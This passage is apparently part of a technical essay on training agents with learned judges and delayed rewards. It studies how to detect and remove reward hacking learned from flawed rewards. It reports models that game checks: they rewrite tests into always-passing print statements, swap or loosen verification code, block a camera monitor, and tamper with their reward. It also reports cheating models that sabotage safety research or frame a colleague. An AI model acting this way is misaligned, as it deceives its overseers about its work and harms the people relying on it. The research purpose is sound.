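The judge was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It read descriptions of two positions, with every player's score and the agent's gold, technologies, cities and units, and gave the probability that one would end with the higher final score. Liu and colleagues trained it on 10,800 pairs by adjusting a small set of added weights. When they adjusted all the weights, the model memorised the training pairs and did no better than chance on new ones.

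| Judge | Accuracy on traps | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.260 | 0.766 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.343 | 0.818 |
| Judge trained on outcomes | 0.775 | 0.878 |

The untrained models, including five frontier models, were right on 26% to 34% of traps, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Warning the frontier models that the visible score can mislead raised their accuracy only to between 32% and 38%. If 26% of pairs are traps, always choosing the higher score would be right on 74% of all pairs, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for the trained judge.

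Most of the judge's advantage came from parts of the description other than the scores. It was still right on 69% of traps with the scores hidden, but on only 11% when it saw nothing else. Under a second set of rules, which it had never seen, its accuracy on traps fell to 59.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 48.8% under those rules, and the gap between the judge and the best frontier model could be due to chance. So a judge fitted to outcomes can lose much of its lead when the rules change.

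Liu and colleagues also tested whether the outcomes were needed. They trained two judges in the same way on the same 3,592 pairs, one using the replayed outcomes and the other using the preferences of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge trained on outcomes was right on 61.0% of traps and 85.9% of other pairs, compared with 39.1% and 76.3% for the judge trained on preferences.

The second judge probably did worse on traps because it learned GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, and GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen the worse position in about half of the traps in the training data. There was only one run of each judge, and the 95% intervals for traps barely overlap (0.481 to 0.677 for the outcome-trained judge and 0.239 to 0.482 for the second). But the outcome-trained judge was also ahead under the unfamiliar rules, by 0.531 to 0.415. If a developer has a stronger model label the stored changes instead of waiting for outcomes,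 the new judge will probably learn the stronger model's mistakes.

### From comparisons to a reward

The judge only compares positions, whereas the trainer needs a number for each one. Liu and colleagues get it from a reference set, a few positions from around the same turn whose final scores are known. The judge compares the new position s with each reference position r, and the program averages the M probabilities that s is better:

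w = (1 / M) · Σ p(s beats r)

It then reads off the reference score at that quantile. Take an invented example with four reference positions that ended with 8, 14, 22 and 30 points. If the judge gives the new position probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of beating them, w is 0.6. The four scores sit at quantiles 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so 0.6 is four fifths of the way from 14 to 22. The position's value is

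Φ(s) = 14 + 0.8 × (22 − 14) = 20.4

Φ, called a potential, is in the same units as the final score, so the reference set works much like a calibration map.

In this example Φ can never go above 30. Once the agent reaches positions worth more than that, they all get values close to 30, and the reward stops distinguishing between them. The trainer therefore tries to refresh the reference set every four policy updates:

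1. It takes 40 recent training games and picks positions whose final scores are evenly spaced in rank. It also keeps the strongest positions played by bots.
2. It uses this candidate set to compute potentials for the 40 games that follow.
3. It measures the rank correlation between those potentials and the real final scores, at turn 40 and at the last decision.
4. It adopts the candidate if both correlations are at least 0.2, and otherwise keeps the old set.

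Testing the candidate on later games is a good idea, and a developer with delayed outcomes could copy it. But a correlation of 0.2 is a lenient threshold, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether a set overvalues every position by the same amount. The choice of set mattered in one run, where replacing scores that ranged from 7 to 33 with scores from 2 to 36 turned a slow decline in the training score into a slow rise. In another run, the score rose with either set.

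The refresh changes the scale but not the judge's weights. If the agent finds a kind of position that the judge overrates, new reference scores won't correct that error.

### How the real score enters the advantage

The agent's reward for a move is the change in potential that follows it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding these changes to the true reward doesn't affect which policy is best, whatever the potential is. Other kinds of bonus can change which policy is best. With this one, an agent that moves to an overrated position gains reward but loses it again when it leaves.

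Liu and colleagues combine the changes using a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. For a decision at position t, the advantage is

A = [Φ(t+1) − Φ(t)] + λ · [Φ(t+2) − Φ(t+1)] + … + λⁿ · [R − Φ(T)]

Here T is the last position, n is T − t, and R is the real final score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, gives later changes less weight. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.9.

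Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the potentials of three successive positions are 20, 26 and 24, and the game then ends with a real score of 18. The advantage of the first decision is:

| Step | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second position | +6 | 1 | +6.00 |
| Second to third position | −2 | 0.9 | −1.80 |
| Third position to real score | −6 | 0.81 | −4.86 |
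| Total | −2 | | −0.66 |

With λ = 1, every weight is 1 and the middle potentials cancel, leaving R − Φ(t), or 18 − 20 = −2. The judge then supplies only a baseline, and as Schulman and colleagues showed, its errors can't bias the policy's updates on average. But every move in a game is compared with the same final score, so it takes many games to tell which moves helped.

With λ = 0.9, the first decision's advantage still includes some of the judge's credit for reaching the second position, along with some of the judge's error. If that position's potential was 10 points too high, the advantage is too high by (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1 point.

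The formula always ends in the real score, but that is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Rearranging it gives

A = (weighted average of R and the later potentials) − Φ(t)

where R has a weight of λⁿ. In the example that is 0.81. With 20 decisions to go it is 0.12, and with 80 it is 0.0002. Early in a long game, then, the advantage depends almost entirely on the judge. A developer who wants the outcome to correct early decisions needs a λ much closer to 1.

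An extra experiment comes closer to the coding agent's situation. In the phase that covers the last 40 turns, Liu and colleagues replaced the real final score with the judge's value for the final position, so each game got a single judged reward. The training score fell by 0.13 points per round. It rose by 0.44 when the judge scored every decision and by about 0.97 when the reward was the real final score. The agent with the single judged reward started from an untrained model and used a fixed reference set, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a judge can rank positions from different games well and yet be a poor substitute for the outcome.

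### Gains in each phase

The agent trained in four phases, first on the last 20 turns of the game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. Each phase had 12 rounds of 64 games. Before and after each phase, the agent played eight games from each of 45 positions that were not in the training data. Its gain from the phase is the difference between the two average final scores.

Liu and colleagues compared three rewards, based on the final score alone, on changes in the running score, and on the judge. For the full game they also tried two mixtures, each starting with one of the first two rewards and shifting to the judge around turn 35. The judge's weight is 0.12 at turn 25, 0.5 at turn 35 and 0.88 at turn 45. The mixtures shift because the judge is nearly useless early on. In turns 10 to 29, its potential had a rank correlation of about 0.1 with the final score, compared with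 0.35 for the running score. The judge's correlation was above 0.4 from turn 30.

These are the average gains over three training runs:

| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Running score, then judge | | | | 5.21 |
| Final score, then judge | | | | 5.15 |

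The judge's best result is the gain of 8.94 in the 80-turn phase. The running score ranked positions better than the judge did at every stage of the game, but much of that score carries over into the final score, and the judge adds information that the running score lacks. This added information explained about a quarter of the variation in final scores in the 80-turn phase, compared with 2% to 11% in the other phases.

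But a gain also depends on where the agent started, and each agent continued from the previous phase under the same reward. One judge-trained agent gained almost nothing in the first two phases (0.3 and −0.4 points), then gained 11.6 points in the 80-turn phase and finished at 52.4. It must have started that phase at about 40.8, almost the same as the untrained model's 40.7. The largest gain in the table's best cell therefore came from an agent that was catching up, and 52.4 was still the lowest score of any agent trained on a single reward.

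### Final scores

After the last phase, the agents were much closer together than their gains suggest:

| Reward | Final score over 120 turns | Games in which the agent was eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.38 | 30.0% |
| Final score only | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Running score | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Running score, then judge | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | 23.35 | 4.0% |

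Training roughly tripled the agents' scores with every reward. Agents trained on the better mixture finished only 0.14 points ahead of those trained on the final score alone. Agents trained on the other mixture gained the most but finished behind those trained on the running score alone, because training on both mixtures started from the judge-trained agents. Counting eliminated players as zero accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the judge-only agents and those trained on the final score.

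The scores in this table probably have about a point of noise, so small differences mean little. The judge-only agents and both mixtures began the last phase from the same checkpoints, so subtracting each gain from the matching final score should give the same starting score for all three, but it gives 18.5, 17.2 and 18.2.

The shared starting point does make it fair to compare the judge alone with the mixtures. Mixing in the final score added 2.1, 2.6 and 2.5 points to the gain in the three runs. The order also mattered, as starting with the judge and shifting to the final score gained an average of only 1.76 points over two runs.

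When the true outcome is available immediately, using a judge alone makes the agent somewhat worse, while using it in the right part of the game leaves the agent about as good. A judge might be more useful when the outcome takes 30 days to arrive, because the alternative is to wait.

### How much three runs can show

In the 80-turn phase, the judge's reward produced a larger gain than the final score did, by 0.7, 6.9 and 4.2 points in the three runs. The average difference is 3.9 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12. More test games would hardly narrow it, since most of the variation is between training runs. Based on the spread here, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.9 points would require about nine runs with each reward.

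*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by training agents 20 times on each of eight simulated robot-control tasks. With three runs, the 95% margin of error was about 40% of the average result, and the ranking of the methods was unclear. With five runs, the margin was 22%. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree so closely that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. The similar results above (2.1, 2.6 and 2.5 points) could also be a coincidence, although results may vary more or less in robot control than in language-model training.

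The evidence for the judge is stronger than that for the reward. On the 300 traps that both models judged, the judge's accuracy was 126% higher than GPT-6 Astra's, with a 95% interval from 76% to 203%. The interval accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same games.

### Outcomes that can't be replayed

Liu and colleagues could check that the same saved game, random seed and moves always led to the same state. This matters because, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains, a rerun from an earlier decision may not show exactly what would have followed unless the system has recorded and restored everything that affects the result.

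For the coding agent, a program can restore the repository and rerun the tests, but it can't restore the maintainers' plans, the other changes they merged that month or users' complaints. A language model could simulate these, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for crediting individual decisions, warns that such a simulation is only a proxy unless someone calibrates it against restored runs. The developer has no such runs here and would have to calibrate it against resolved changes instead.

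Replay also supplied far more outcomes than a software project can. At least 2,900 of the judge's training positions were replayed eight times each, which gave about 23,000 completed games. A code change gets only one, noisy outcome. Suppose maintainers would keep one change with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. In 74% of cases both changes get the same outcome, so neither wins. When the outcomes differ, the change with the lower probability is the one kept 31% of the time. A judge can still learn from labels like these, but it needs far more pairs.

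Labels can also come from comparing attempts that have already run. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks for attempts at the same task that are identical up to some point and then diverge. It labels the direction that led to the better result, and keeps only cases where the result clearly follows from the choice. This needs no replay, but both attempts must have an outcome. For the coding agent, hidden tests would have to supply the outcomes, because the maintainers merge at most one attempt at a task.

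The last term of the advantage, R − Φ(T), would also be missing on day 0. In Freeciv, R was available before the trainer made any update from a game, so it never had to undo anything. The coding agent's trainer would have to leave the term out and add it a month later as a second update. At λ = 0.9, most of this late correction would fall on the last few steps of a long task and hardly any on the first steps, even if the mistake that led to the revert came at the beginning.

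## Find out whether behaviour learned from wrong rewards remains, and remove it

A corrected reward doesn't erase what the policy learned from the wrong one. Suppose the coding agent's judge used to pass one kind of fault, and after 60 updates most of the agent's changes contain it. The reverts have exposed the fault, and the developer has retrained the judge to catch it. The developer still has to decide which policy to train on the corrected reward:

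- the current policy, which keeps everything the agent has learned, including the fault
- a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the fault became common
- the base policy, meaning the model as it was before any reinforcement learning

Continuing to train the current policy keeps the progress that restarting from the base policy would lose. The choice depends mainly on whether the current policy can still unlearn the behaviour it learned from wrong rewards. A late second update on the old changes also continues from the current policy, so it has the same limits.

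### Why continuing can fail

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. Call a change honest if it does the task without the fault. If the policy writes an honest change 1% of the time, the chance that a group of 8 attempts contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 0.077

In the other 92% of groups, all eight attempts have the fault and get the same corrected reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy writes an honest change 20% of the time, 83% of groups contain at least one.

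The only honest attempt in a group is strongly reinforced, with an advantage of +2.65. But when just 1% of attempts are honest, such groups are so rare that progress is slow. For a policy that chooses between a faulty and an honest kind of change, the average update towards honesty is about 13 times as large when 20% of attempts are honest as when 1% are.

Penalising every faulty change without subtracting the group's mean gives every group an update, but it has the same limit as the late second update. When the honest share is 1%, each faulty change shifts the log-odds only a twentieth as far as when the share is 20%.

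Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that in some settings the policy came to produce only hacks, so training had no wanted behaviour to reinforce.

Rare behaviour can still become common during training. In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B gamed its coding tasks, or tried to, in only 0.09% of attempts before reinforcement learning, yet it learned to do so during training. At that rate, only about one in 140 groups of eight attempts contains such an attempt. A model that works honestly in just 1% of attempts could therefore still learn to do so more often. But cheating probably spreads more easily than honest work, because one trick for fooling a test works on many tasks, while an honest solution to one task may help little with the next.

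Before reinforcement learning resumes, the developer can raise the policy's share of honest outputs by fine-tuning it on changes already in the store that the maintainers kept and that don't have the fault. *IR³* (2026) proposes a similar method, which picks out the policy's own clean outputs and amplifies them. It also proposes three ways to continue with reinforcement learning: use only the clean part of the original reward, subtract a penalty for hacking, or raise that penalty automatically whenever hacking exceeds a limit. All three still need the policy to sample some honest outputs. The first also includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original, which slows the repair if the original is the faulty policy.

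### Recoveries that don't last

A fall in the fault rate can be temporary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models programming problems and permission to edit the tests. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own code failed the new tests too. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always succeeded. Both models did this in all five runs.

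The return of cheating depended on how much reward the models earned from honest solutions. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower.

This experiment rewarded cheating throughout, so it didn't test a corrected reward. Its result still applies if the retrained judge passes some faulty changes, as most will. If the agent can rarely do a task honestly, the few remaining false passes may be its best source of reward. The developer should therefore resume training on tasks that the agent can solve, and keep counting how often the fault occurs after it seems to have gone. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production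 RL*, also saw some models forget how to hack and then relearn it.

### Four rounds of retraining

The best evidence on where to restart comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters on reward models with 70 million, and a much larger reward model, with 7 billion, stood in for the truth. Each of their four rounds went as follows:

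1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The large model chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small reward model learns from the choices.
4. A policy trains on the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

This cycle is the same as the coding agent's, except that the large model gives its verdicts immediately. Wolf and colleagues ran most versions eight times and varied the data, the reward and the policy at the start of each round.

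They trained the new reward model on the latest round's choices, on all choices so far, or on a mixed sample no larger than one round. Training on all choices so far worked best. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest choices alone, so the benefit probably came mostly from having up to four times as much data. A developer who waits a month for each outcome therefore has good reason to keep old outcomes in the training data.

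The reward came either from the latest reward model alone or from combining it with its predecessors, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. None of the combinations clearly beat the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the best method by the fourth round.

Retraining helped a great deal when each round started from the base policy. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy. Nats here measure how much the policy's output probabilities have changed. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

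The starting policy made a large difference:

| Policy at the start of each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Base policy | The true score improved every round |
| Blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The score improved on average, but badly overoptimised runs did not recover |
| Last round's final policy | The policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

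By the end, the policy carried forward had trained for four times as many steps as the one that restarted, so it didn't fail for lack of training. The data don't explain the failure either, because the restarted policy did well with the same kind of mixed sample. Wolf and colleagues blame the long training, which had concentrated the policy's probability on fewer outputs. As in the earlier sampling problem, the policy then rarely sampled others.

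The experiment does not isolate that problem, though. Each new reward model had its own errors, which the policy exploited in round two, so some of the later damage may have come from new wrong rewards rather than from behaviour learned from the old ones.

### An agent that did unlearn

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in an appendix to *MONA*. Their agent moves around a small grid and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box delivered. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing every box into the hole.

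MONA trains the agent on the immediate reward for each move plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the move will be later. Future rewards don't count, so a move that blocks the camera earns nothing for the extra boxes it makes possible. In this test, the overseer's estimates came from a policy that always did the task as intended, so they were exactly right.

Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always cheated. The policy stopped cheating and learned to deliver a single box in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. They plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others looked similar.

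Several differences could explain why this agent recovered and the chat policies didn't. The most important may be that MONA scores every move. Suppose honest behaviour takes five unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The whole sequence then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a trainer that rewards only complete sequences will almost never have one to reinforce. But a given good move will appear in 57% of groups of eight, and a trainer that scores single moves can reinforce it even if the rest of the attempt is bad.

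The grid is also tiny, so an agent can soon find alternatives by trying a few random moves, whereas a chat model can write an enormous number of different answers. The overseer made no mistakes, while each of Wolf and colleagues' reward models could mislead the policy again. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

The coding agent resembles the chat policies in all three respects. It gets one reward per change, it can write countless different changes, and its retrained judge is still imperfect. The developer could make it more like the grid agent by having the judge score separate steps, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it.

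### Choosing where to restart

To measure how much honest behaviour is left, the developer can have the current policy attempt about 100 tasks on which the fault is common, eight times each, and count how many groups of eight contain both honest and faulty changes. If most groups are mixed, it is reasonable to continue training. If most contain only faulty changes, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or fine-tune on honest examples before continuing.

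The stored outputs help in choosing a checkpoint, because each one records the policy version that wrote it. Suppose the fault appeared in 2% of changes on day 0, 5% on day 8 and 60% on day 30. At two updates a day, returning to the day-8 policy discards 44 updates, while returning to day 0 discards 60. The low rate on day 8 doesn't prove that the policy is unaffected, since eight days of false passes have already pushed it towards the fault. But the day-8 policy still writes plenty of honest changes, so training can correct it.

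Going back to an earlier checkpoint also makes some of the stored outcomes more useful. The day-8 policy wrote the day-8 changes, so the trainer can learn from their outcomes without correcting for a different policy. Wolf and colleagues did not test intermediate checkpoints. The closest thing they tested was a blend of old and new weights, which failed on badly overoptimised runs. This is a reason to risk choosing a checkpoint that is too early rather than one that is too late.

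### Training new policies on a repaired reward

Retraining a policy from scratch removes behaviour learned from the old reward, but the new policy can still exploit any errors left in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this in four simulations: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a grid of tomato plants. Each began with a flawed reward. The insulin reward, for example, gave too much weight to the cost of treatment, so a policy trained on it saved money but harmed the patient's health.

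Their method leaves the original reward in place and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

To learn g, the method compares runs by the current policy with runs by a reference policy, such as an older one. A simulated person picks the better run according to the true reward. If the original reward ranks the pair correctly, the method keeps g near zero for both runs. Otherwise, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise the reward for the better one. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so the data can eventually outweigh them.

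With the comparisons available, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Even a randomly initialised reference worked, so the reference doesn't need to be good. A developer could use an older checkpoint of the coding agent as the reference, because comparing its changes with the current agent's would show what the wrong rewards had altered.

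New policies trained on the repaired reward also did well with different random seeds. With longer training, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In the insulin simulation they got worse once training went beyond the length used during the repair. The longer training presumably produced behaviour that the comparisons had never covered. Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy likewise learned new ways to exploit a retrained reward model. The coding agent's developer should therefore treat a repaired reward as tested only for the length of training used to find its faults, and collect new outcomes before training for longer.

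### Keeping the unwanted behaviour in removable parameters

Ward and colleagues let the policy learn the unwanted behaviour, but in a part of the network that they can delete. Their method, gradient routing, works like this:

1. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to discard.
2. A monitor flags attempts that contain known unwanted behaviour.
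3. A flagged attempt updates only the neurons to be discarded. Any other attempt updates both sets.
4. Some training takes place with the discard set switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
5. At the end, they delete the discard set.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the policy gains nothing by hiding a hack from it.

The test used an arithmetic game in which Qwen3-8B returned a solution and the program that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing a rule from the check, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the replaced checks. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

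| Training method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | Replaced the check in most attempts |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | No replaced checks, but removed a rule in about 26% of attempts |
| Two sets of neurons without routing, one then deleted | About 22% |
| Gradient routing, before deletion | Replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | Almost none of any kind |

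A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalty had worked perfectly. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model trained with gradient routing solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems after deletion than before training, which was about as good as the best alternative.

This method has a drawback when outcomes are delayed: the flag must exist when the trainer makes the update, so a revert on day 30 can't redirect an update from day 0. The coding agent's trainer could route changes that contain faults already on a list, but not changes whose faults nobody has discovered yet.

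A second version of gradient routing suits the delay in learning true outcomes better, because it fine-tunes a model on stored work. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When a prompt then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. Before this fine-tuning, the model cheated on about 30% of them, as did a version fine-tuned on data with all the cheating removed. A version fine-tuned without routing cheated on about 80%. When the prompt didn't ask for cheating, models trained with most of the methods cheated less than 5% of the time, and gradient routing had no clear advantage. Each figure comes from a single training run.

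The coding agent's developer could do the same with changes whose outcomes are known. It would start from an old checkpoint and route the reverted changes into neurons that it later deletes. Nobody seems to have tried this with real reverts. The method can fail if the deleted neurons have learned something useful, or if unflagged faults have little in common with flagged ones.

### Effects on other behaviour

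Wrong rewards can change behaviour on tasks where they were never given. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that they could game, starting with one they could game through flattery. Some of the models tampered with their own reward in a later task. Training them not to game the earlier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in tests unrelated to the training. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but some of the bad behaviour remained when the models worked as agents, which chat-like tests alone would have missed.

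Later work supports the effect but makes its size less certain. Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but other bad behaviour increased only in some. When the prompt described the hacks, the worst-affected runs averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% over six tests of bad behaviour. When the models had instead read synthetic documents about the hacks, the average reached 12.8%. Much of the increase came from one test, in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague for a violation. One model did so 65% of the time. The largest model hardly changed when the prompt described the hacks.

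In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct solution would fail. Bad behaviour in other tests rose at about the time the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from such prompts, so this remedy may depend on the model.

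They also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as harmless. The model then said it approved of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for bad behaviour over four runs, while models that had not been trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A model's statements about its behaviour are therefore poor evidence of what remains from its training.

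The spread may be weaker when the wrong rewards come from a judge's ordinary mistakes. In these experiments, prompts or documents described the tricks to the model before it used them. An agent has less reason to connect a subtle fault with cheating when the judge, and perhaps the agent itself, can't recognise the fault. This is only a guess, so a test for persistence should still include unrelated tasks.

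### A test for persistence

The test compares a corrected policy with one that trained on true outcomes from the start. Here too, coding tasks with hidden tests can replace the real outcomes, and the developer can imitate the delay by withholding the results for 60 updates:

1. Train one policy for 60 updates on the old judge's scores, then for 120 updates on the hidden-test results. This is the corrected policy.
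2. Train a comparison policy on the hidden-test results for all 180 updates, with the same starting model, tasks and number of attempts. Save a copy after 120 updates.
3. Repeat both runs at least five times with different random seeds.
4. Test every policy on the faulty cases, on similar unseen cases and on unrelated tasks.

The saved copy is needed because comparing policies at equal compute can't show whether the effects of the wrong rewards persist or the policy only lost training time. After 180 updates, the corrected policy has had only 120 with correct rewards. If it does worse than the finished comparison policy but as well as the saved copy, the wrong rewards wasted 60 updates and did no further harm. If it does worse than the saved copy, they also made later learning harder.

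The faulty cases should be new tasks that invite the fault the judge used to approve. The similar cases should invite other faults that a careless judge might miss, and the corrected reward must never have penalised those faults in training. These similar cases would catch a policy that has switched faults, like the one that stopped replacing checks and began removing rules. The unrelated tasks should include both agentic work and conversation.

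Each test set needs several kinds of loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games so that a program could detect their use with certainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited a planted bug in 36% of runs but never read its opponent's secret instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% and read the instructions in 34%. A test with only one of these loopholes could have ranked either model as the worse cheater, depending on which loophole it used. Most models also cheated more on harder tasks, so all the policies should be tested on equally difficult tasks.

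The developer should run each task with and without a hint that a shortcut exists. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, both fine-tuned on known exploits, each found about 35% of 13 new kinds of exploit when a prompt asked them to look. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%. The runs without a hint measure how often the policy takes shortcuts by habit. A policy that can still find shortcuts when prompted, but doesn't otherwise use them, may not need repair.

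These results would mean different things:

| Corrected policy compared with the saved copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More faults on the faulty cases only | The old habit persists |
| More faults on similar cases only | The policy has replaced the known fault with others |
| More faults on both | A broader tendency persists |
| Worse behaviour on unrelated tasks | The wrong rewards have had wider effects |
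| No difference on any set | The test found no persistence |

The clearest sign that the behaviour remains would be that all five corrected policies have higher fault rates than any of the five saved copies, and that the gap does not close after another 120 updates with correct rewards. If the wrong rewards had no lasting effect, all five corrected policies would have higher fault rates by chance once in 252 tests. With three runs of each, this would happen once in 20. If the gap keeps shrinking, the policy is still recovering, and the developer can weigh further training against going back to a saved copy.

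A hidden tendency may show up only when the fault is rewarded again. To check for one, the developer can train copies of both policies on the old judge's rewards for a few updates and count how often the fault appears. If both start with the same fault rate but the rate rises much faster in the corrected policy, the correction has suppressed the fault without fully removing what the policy learned.

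If the fault appears in none of 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is more than three times the rate from which Qwen3-4B learned to cheat.
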